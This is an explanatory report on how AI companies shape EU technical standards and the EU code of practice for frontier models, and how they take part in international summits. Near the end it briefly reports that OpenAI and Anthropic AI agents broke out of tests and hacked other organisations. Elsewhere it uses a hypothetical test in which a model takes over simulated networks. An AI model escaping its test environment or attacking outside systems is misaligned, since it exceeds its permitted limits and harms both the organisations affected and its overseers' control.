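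The membership fee is a small expense for a large company. An engineer's time is a bigger commitment, and few members give much of it. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A company that lets one engineer spend half the week on a draft may have more influence than a dozen members who only read the emails.

### From proposal to ballot

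A standard begins as a proposal with a title, a scope and a reason for doing the work. If enough national bodies support it, a working group starts drafting under a convenor, who runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus. Consensus means that no important party keeps up a serious objection, even if not everyone agrees.

The working group also has an editor, who "holds the pen". The job is more than clerical because drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, explained that a company with an internal policy can submit it and shape the text everyone else works from. For example, the supplier of a hiring program might submit its own test for bias, which compares results for men and women but ignores age. Anyone who wants to add age must then write new text, defend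 it and persuade the group to accept it, while the supplier already complies with the draft.

The other experts respond with written comments that each identify a clause, explain the problem and propose new wording. The group records whether it accepts each change. In a standard, "shall" creates a requirement, while "should" creates a recommendation that a company can ignore and still claim to meet the standard. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money and that lobbying had kept many international standards at the level of recommendations. Only requirements help to give a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 often cannot copy SC 42's text unchanged.

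CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to a public Enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. After the working group deals with the comments, the final text normally goes to a Formal Vote and then to publication. Earlier working documents are confidential, so the Enquiry is an outsider's best chance to see what the committee has written.

Recent editions of CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations require a double majority. At least 55% of the national bodies casting a vote must be in favour, and their countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions count towards neither figure. For a simplified example, suppose only the 27 EU countries take part, with about 450 million people. Germany has 84 million, France 69 million and the Netherlands 18 million.

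| Who does not vote in favour | National bodies in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France vote against | 25 of 27 (93%) | 297 of 450 million (66%) | Passes |
| Germany, France and the Netherlands vote against | 24 of 27 (89%) | 279 of 450 million (62%) | Fails |
| Germany and the Netherlands vote against; France abstains | 24 of 26 (92%) | 279 of 381 million (73%) | Passes |

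In the second ballot, the Dutch vote defeats a standard that 24 countries support. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 52 listed members on the Dutch AI committee, 30 of them from industry, so a few active people there could decide whether a European standard passes. The thirteen smallest EU countries, with only about a tenth of the population, could also block it together, because the other fourteen bodies would fall short of the required 55%. A company with offices across Europe can try to block a standard either way.

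### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people. It must also choose controls, justify any it leaves out, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can check this and issue a certificate.

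The standard does not set a minimum accuracy, limit dangerous capabilities, or require particular tests. A developer could allow its model to take over either ten or thirty of the forty simulated networks and hold the same certificate, as long as it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. The certificate is useful evidence that someone at the company is in charge of AI risks. But because it covers the company's management, it does not show that a particular model is safe.

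In JTC 21, large American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard, according to the expert who sat on both committees. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and also edited the corresponding project in JTC 21. But the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, the supplier of our hiring program could have weighed unfairness to applicants against its own lost profits.

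The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for this purpose. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keep what fitted and rewrite the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies had wanted the delay, but it offered no direct proof. Microsoft's text was not adopted unchanged, even though the company led the drafting on both committees, but smaller companies that needed a European standard still had to wait for one.

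### What a presumption of conformity is worth

Without a harmonised standard, the supplier of the hiring program must work out what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and then persuade a regulator that it got the answer right. If the supplier meets a harmonised standard on accuracy, the regulator has to show that the program nevertheless breaks the law. For some biometric systems, a supplier may also assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must pay an independent body to do so.

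The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, as the European Commission noted in its request to CEN and CENELEC. The supplier could still face a claim under discrimination law. Shrishak warned that a company could complete every prescribed step for finding and correcting bias in its data, "and then the harm may still be there".

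The European Commission has to assess each standard before citing it. According to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, its own officials do this for AI, using a checklist. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product, not the company's resources. Tests must be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tested the checklist on all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

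### Who writes the European standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for the committee's name, then added people whom others had described as members and a few from sources such as conference biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society groups. The other 29 were in other categories. Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the total.

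The list was incomplete, and the group could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the total at more than 200. If it were exactly 200, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would make up 39% if nobody missing from the list came from industry, and about 68% if everyone missing did. The group saw no reason to suspect bias in who reported their membership online. But consultants looking for clients have more reason to advertise a seat than civil servants, so the true share could well be below 55%.

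The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025. Membership may have changed between the two statements, or the categories may differ. The Commission did not give a response rate or define "independent", which might include some people Corporate Europe Observatory counted as consultants.

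Outsiders can better judge who writes the standards by looking at who employs the editors and convenors, since neither figure shows this. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of the editors worked for companies. In JTC 21, an organisation representing small businesses convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness.

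These two organisations are among the four that EU law recognises as representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They receive EU money but have no vote. The trade union confederation gets an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work in every industry, and large companies can easily spend more than that on AI standards alone.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning broad legal duties into workable specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience. The companies that will use the standards can also spot requirements that no product could meet. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, AI suppliers could not take part. These are good reasons to include engineers from AI companies, but those engineers could contribute just as much if the public knew who employed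 them.

The Commission itself had trouble finding out who employed the experts. CEN and CENELEC's online platform showed its officials which national body had appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. A national committee may therefore think a proposal has independent support from three countries when its supporters all work for the same company.

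Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

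The Commission accepted this duty in its reply. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers but did not draft anything. The court had said the public must be able to read finished standards, but the Commission refused to treat minutes and drafts the same way. In its view, a draft has no legal effect, and publishing the preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

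The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Because the inquiry was about the Commission's supervision, her decision does not settle whether companies have too much influence inside JTC 21.

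### Missed deadlines and the faster procedure

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but JTC 21 fell far behind. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public Enquiry. A draft that passed the Enquiry vote would skip the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next edition.

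CEN and CENELEC argued that this balanced speed with openness, since the Enquiry would still be open to everyone, and said they had consulted the four recognised organisations. But these organisations cannot vote, so they depend on persuading people in the working groups, which would now see the six drafts only when they were nearly finished. A national body that spotted a flaw would have to either vote against the whole standard or accept the flaw until the next edition, and by then companies might already be relying on a presumption of conformity. This makes the Commission's assessment more important, because it may be the last chance to stop a defective text.

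If the standards are late or inadequate, the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. This gives the Commission some leverage over a committee that is slow or writes weak requirements. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use the power, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. To write them, its officials would need to find the technical knowledge they now get from JTC 21, much of it from company engineers.

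The wait is also less urgent now because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The quality management standard that caused the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was published in the summer of 2026 as EN 18286, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of its paperwork, but it must meet the European standard to benefit from the presumption of conformity. Quality management is only one of the ten areas on the Commission's list. The supplier of a hiring program, for example, also needs to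 know how to test for accuracy and what human oversight should involve.

The Commission also wants to change the wider system through a new law on European standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the proposal, which includes requests through common specifications and new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, promotes open-source software and welcomed the proposal. EU legislators still have to agree on it, so any new transparency rules will probably come too late for the first AI standards.

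### The American route

The United States has no general equivalent of a harmonised standard. Private bodies write most of its technical standards, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency without regulatory powers, publishes guidance. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how organisations can identify, measure and manage risks but, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets them decide how much risk to accept. Companies took part through workshops and written comments on public drafts, so outsiders could see more of the process than they can in JTC 21.

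The framework is voluntary, but some state laws give it legal effect. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation, for instance through an internal review, and has substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. This resembles a presumption of conformity, except that the company has to prove its case. No federal agency first checks whether the guidance satisfies the Texas law, whereas the Commission would check a European standard.

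American companies that want to work in SC 42 join the US mirror committee, run by INCITS, a private standards organisation. The American National Standards Institute then casts the country's vote. Every participating country has one vote, so an American company also gains from joining mirror committees abroad.

CAISI, which is part of NIST, offers frontier developers a more direct way to influence standards. Its staff test models under voluntary agreements with the companies, so they can learn which tests work before a committee starts writing. CAISI and a developer might refine the test on forty simulated networks together, publish it as guidance and later propose it to SC 42. The committee would get a test already tried on real models, but the developer would have helped choose the networks and the scoring in private, and other members might find it hard to reopen those choices. CAISI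 also has a national interest to defend, since in 2025 the Commerce Department told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

NIST has also experimented with writing the first draft of a standard itself. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025, staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body. One of the first topics was how developers should document their models and datasets. Companies can comment on a zero draft like anyone else, and the standards body can rewrite it, but the committee starts from NIST's text instead of one that the best-prepared company might otherwise have supplied.

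## Negotiating the EU code of practice and deciding whether to sign

The EU's code of practice for frontier models came out in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, but the companies it would apply to took part at every stage. Each company then had to decide whether to sign.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers must write technical documentation for the companies that build products on their models and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

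The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the EU market. It presumes that a model is advanced enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about 12 days. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

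The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter assumed that these extra duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria based on models' capabilities. Otherwise, much smaller developers would have to follow procedures designed for companies like OpenAI, with only somewhat less paperwork.

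The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### Drafting the code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The others covered how developers should identify systemic risks, reduce them by technical means and manage them within the company. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The European Commission eventually counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

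The chairs published a draft, took written comments and questions from the participants, and revised the text. They received 354 submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission. They warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a suggestion they had accepted might still be dropped from the final version, so a company had to keep defending any point it won. The third draft came out in March 2025, about a month late, because the chairs wanted more time to work in comments from industry (Kroet, 2025). The final code followed on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

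Most participants had little chance to argue with the chairs in person. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for their favorites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could not speak unprompted or type comments; they could only react with emojis. These details come from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl.

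Model developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other participants never received the promised minutes, according to the investigation's sources. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

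### What changed between drafts

The second draft required every signatory to assess systemic risks and let signatories choose whether to consider additional risks. It classed large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that it should be an additional risk, and the third draft made that change. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from the shared wording that the two competitors had coordinated their positions.

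The drafters gave a different reason for treating such risks this way, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*. They argued that a general-purpose model's developer cannot know everything customers will do with it, so the company that builds a hiring program on the model should answer for any discrimination that results. But a bias in the model can reach hundreds of hiring programs at once, and their suppliers may have no way to remove it.

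Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament protested. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes the members as calling it a "dangerous, undemocratic move" to narrow the Act through a code. The final text partly reversed this narrowing. A signatory must now consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, when it lists the systemic risks its model could pose. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a new model marks down older job applicants, its developer could point out that weaker models do the same and drop the risk from the list.

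Signatories cannot drop four other risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thought lawmakers had secured provisions on fundamental rights while developers had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

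Developers fought hardest over copyright. The second draft would have required them to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information. A participant from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

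Industry bodies called the external risk assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* by the law firm Slaughter and May. The final code still requires external evaluation, with two exceptions.

### What a signatory has to do

Suppose the developer with the test on forty simulated networks signs the code. Its safety framework must set measurable risk levels and justify them, so the company would have to explain why it accepts a model that takes over ten networks but not one that takes over eleven. It must also leave a safety margin in case the test underestimates what the model can do, perhaps by delaying release if the model takes over eight. By the day of release, the company normally has to give the AI Office a report with its test results, samples of what the model did in each relevant test, and its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office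 does not have to approve the report before release, and the company still chooses the limit of ten networks.

Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, and the code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most tests. The company can skip this testing if the model is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier one, or if the company searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. A company could easily avoid independent testing by searching half-heartedly, although it must justify the missing evaluation in its report.

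After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Google's proposed FARO, by contrast, would keep audit reports confidential. The code also requires a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

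The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. If a summary does not mention an outside evaluator, a reader can ask the company which exception it relied on.

### The complaint about privileged access

The developers kept their special access after the workshops. Late in the drafting, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and showed the latest text only to them, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a think tank. The US government also applied pressure with a letter opposing the code, Kroet (2025) reported in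 *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. According to its sources, they reviewed or summarised written submissions. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won an award as a Microsoft partner, and the think tank CEPS, another of the consultants, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not illegal and did not automatically create a conflict of interest, but could be a problem from a democratic point of view.

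Google made the opposite complaint in a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, saying that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other participants did far outnumber developers in the plenary, but developers had more opportunities to explain themselves to the people writing the text.

Some separate meetings were justified, because only a developer can say how long its tests take or which parts of a model an evaluator can safely see. But the chairs could still have published the minutes, and the Commission could have sent the latest draft to every participant on the same day.

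It is harder to tell how much the access changed the code. The best evidence of influence is that the third draft moved discrimination to the optional list, as two companies had asked. But the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory saw were addressed to governments, and the drafters had their own argument for the change. Defenders of the code can reply that it kept both incident reporting and outside evaluation. The Act requires incident reporting, so keeping it shows little about the drafters' independence. Outside evaluation is better evidence, because the Act leaves more room for developers to do their own testing and the industry had openly attacked the requirement.

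The companies could also threaten not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had come to judge the code's success by how many big American companies signed it, which gave each company a reason to hold out for a weaker text. They pointed out that the Commission could make the code the official standard for judging compliance even if those companies didn't sign. If the Commission were willing to do that, it would have less reason to bargain.

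### Deciding whether to sign

The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations.

To sign, a senior executive with the authority to bind the company completes a form, and the company can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission. The AI Office then focuses on whether the company follows the code, instead of asking it to show that its own methods satisfy the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The AI Office promised not to fault signatories still implementing the commitments during the first year, but that period ended in August 2026.

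Counsel should not overstate these benefits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* cautions that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Following it therefore carries less legal weight than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

The main drawback of signing is the work it requires. A signatory has to give outside evaluators access and computing power, keep some records for at least ten years and assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level up to the board. The simplest way to meet this last commitment includes having a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. A company that already has a safety framework and a testing team will find much of this familiar, but one whose head of research also decides what is safe would have to reorganise.

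A company that refuses to sign must comply with the AI Act by other adequate means and report them to the AI Office. It is also expected to explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with those in the code, so its lawyers have to study the code anyway. The company may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company is doing. Refusing makes most sense for a company that wants to do something substantially different from the code, or that objects to one measure enough to accept the extra requests.

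Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that American courts would treat a refusal to follow the code as a lack of reasonable care, exposing the company to large damages after an accident. That prediction is speculative, because an American court can ignore a voluntary European code. Signing carries a similar risk, since a victim's lawyer could quote any commitments the company had broken.

### How the developers chose

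Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. Kroet and Hess report in *Meta won't sign EU's AI Code, but who will?* that Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which the company said it had long championed. OpenAI saw the code as a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe.

Google also signed, but publicly objected to delays in approvals, demands to disclose trade secrets and requirements that went beyond existing copyright law, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google's Kent Walker acknowledged that the final version was better for Europe's economy than earlier ones, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Signing with reservations gave Google the easier route to compliance and put its objections on record for the next revision.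 The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Signing a single chapter lets a developer accept the code's safety rules while limiting the extra scrutiny to the subjects on which it disagrees.

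Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and overreach. The code is more detailed than the Act, and a company that does not sign has some reason to fear that the AI Office will judge it against the code anyway. But Meta could use a gap analysis to identify each measure it considers excessive and explain why the law does not require it. The final wording was probably not the only reason for the refusal. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta had announced in February 2025, five months before the code was finished, that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory reported a more conditional position, with Meta's top lobbyist demanding significant changes before the company would sign.

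By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter. In April the Commission had listed 28. Eight small organisations had since disappeared from the list and one had joined, while all the large signatories remained. Meta and all the major Chinese developers were still absent.

The Chinese developers have the same duties if they place their models on the EU market, but enforcing those duties may be harder. Many let anyone download their models, so an order to withdraw a model would not remove the copies that European companies already have. A fine also puts less pressure on a developer with few assets or customers in Europe.

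### The Commission's powers and fines

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff talk with a company about the company's risk assessments. It uses its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

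Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the source code and weights of a model it is evaluating, and for all the access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months.

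Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach, before opening proceedings. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Washington would have required the US government to persuade a court before it could block a model.

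The Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €3 billion. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover. The Commission can impose much smaller fines, but the largest developers risk far more than the $1 million per violation that California can demand.

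The Commission has few people to use these powers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. They also recommended offering higher pay and approaching leading researchers directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and act early, since the first three to six months would shape the years that followed.

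The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, as the chairs had recommended, and can draw on a new panel of 60 independent scientists, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. An employee who knows that a company's search for outside evaluators was a sham can now tell the regulator directly.

### Signers and non-signers since 2025

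The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are using it to manage systemic risks. It bases this claim on reports and dialogues that are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well any provider is using the code to manage those risks.

Signing has not protected companies from investigation. The Commission is considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, after their AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Signatories can therefore still have serious safety failures, but these incidents do not show that they are more careless than Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what had happened, and a company that disclosed less would look safer.

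A fair comparison would also have to account for the fact that companies with strong safety teams had less to lose by signing. Researchers would need to compare each developer's practices before and after July 2025 to see whether it began using outside evaluators for every major release, delayed any release because of a test result, or reported incidents faster. The AI Office has been collecting much of this information and could publish totals for signatories and non-signatories without revealing trade secrets.

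## Representing a company at summits and international bodies

Any interested company could apply to help draft the EU code. International meetings are harder to enter because their members are states, so a company needs permission to attend.

### Getting into the room

A host government can invite a company's chief executive to a summit, and an international organisation can appoint an employee to a panel of experts. Business associations send recommendations and speakers on behalf of many companies. Some organisations admit companies as observers or as members with limited rights, and a government can put a company's employee on its own delegation.

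| Route | Who lets the company in | Speaking | Drafting | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's invitation | The host government | In the time the host allows | Informal comments, if officials share a draft | None |
| Expert appointment | The organisation or its member states | Freely, in a personal capacity | Helps write the panel's report | A say in the report, which only advises governments |
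| Business group | The group's members | Through the group's representative | Recommendations and written comments | None |
| Observer or non-state member | The organisation | When the chair allows | Can often propose text | Usually none |
| National delegation | The company's government | When the head of delegation allows | Helps shape the country's position | The country votes |

Anthropic's Jack Clark sits on a commission of the ITU, a UN agency that lets companies pay to become "sector members". These companies' engineers can submit technical proposals, but only states vote on ITU treaties. The American delegation to the ITU's 2012 treaty conference in Dubai included people from Google and Microsoft. Company employees on a national delegation can learn and influence their government's negotiating position, but they must then support it even where their employer disagrees.

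Business groups regularly take part in events around the G7, the group of seven large democratic economies. The technology trade associations of the G7 countries and the EU published joint recommendations on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met (Breare, 2026, *techUK joins TECH7 Summit in Paris to launch joint statement*). Officials have usually settled most of a ministerial text by then, so a company that wants to change the wording has to reach them weeks earlier. The published statement mainly puts the company's position on record.

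Before a summit, policy staff find out what the host wants from the session and send a short paper to the "sherpas", the officials who negotiate the text for each leader. They also write a speech of a few minutes and a one-page briefing on each person the chief executive will meet. Lawyers check every promise in the speech, and the safety team must confirm that the company can keep it. If the chief executive wants to offer other governments the test on forty simulated networks, someone must first decide whether sharing it would help attackers.

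During the session, the staff often wait outside, arrange private meetings and brief reporters. Afterwards they record who asked for what and find someone at the company to carry out each promise. Otherwise an informal promise can easily go unkept, because the engineers who would have to carry it out may never hear of it.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the leading developers to discuss testing models before release. The companies attended mainly because governments wanted to examine their products. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed safety pledges of their own.

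The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private spending on AI in France, which made companies valuable to the host for reasons unrelated to safety. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that the United States and Britain declined to sign any of the summit's three statements, and that US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

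Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai gave speeches at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which also included a large trade exhibition. The Indian hosts emphasised the spread of AI to developing countries, where the companies were looking for customers. Over four summits, the developers had moved from answering questions about their models to helping hosts promote the benefits of AI. Host governments that hope to announce new data centres also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that would build them.

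Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reports. Businesses can already join the "Road to Geneva" preparatory events and consultations, which lets smaller companies take part without a personal invitation.

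The Swiss government originally expected to pay for the summit from existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsorship, according to BAKOM. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the government now puts the cost at about six million francs and insists that sponsorship must carry no influence. A large developer could easily pay the whole amount. Journalists could check whether the rule works by comparing the list of sponsors with the list of speakers.

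### The lunch at Evian

The G7 leaders met AI executives over a working lunch in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) counts it as only the second formal session with business leaders at a G7 summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Five days before the Evian lunch, the US order on foreign access had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Kroet reported that this confirmed European fears that Washington could suddenly cut off American AI.

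The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* names guests from twelve companies:

- From the United States came Altman, Amodei, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia run companies based in Britain.
- Arthur Mensch of Mistral came from France, Aidan Gomez of Cohere from Canada and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs from Germany.
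- Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India also sent executives.

President Donald Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also took part. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on American companies, since a developer from every G7 country attended.

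According to The Next Web, two anonymous sources told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei wanted its members to share access to frontier models, exclude China from their trade in chips and components, and work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Hassabis also asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies.

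Altman proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial expert analysis of models' capabilities and dangers, and help governments cooperate. He told the leaders that democratic governments should make the rules. His proposal sounds less US-centered than the other two, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that the United States would lead the process, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*.

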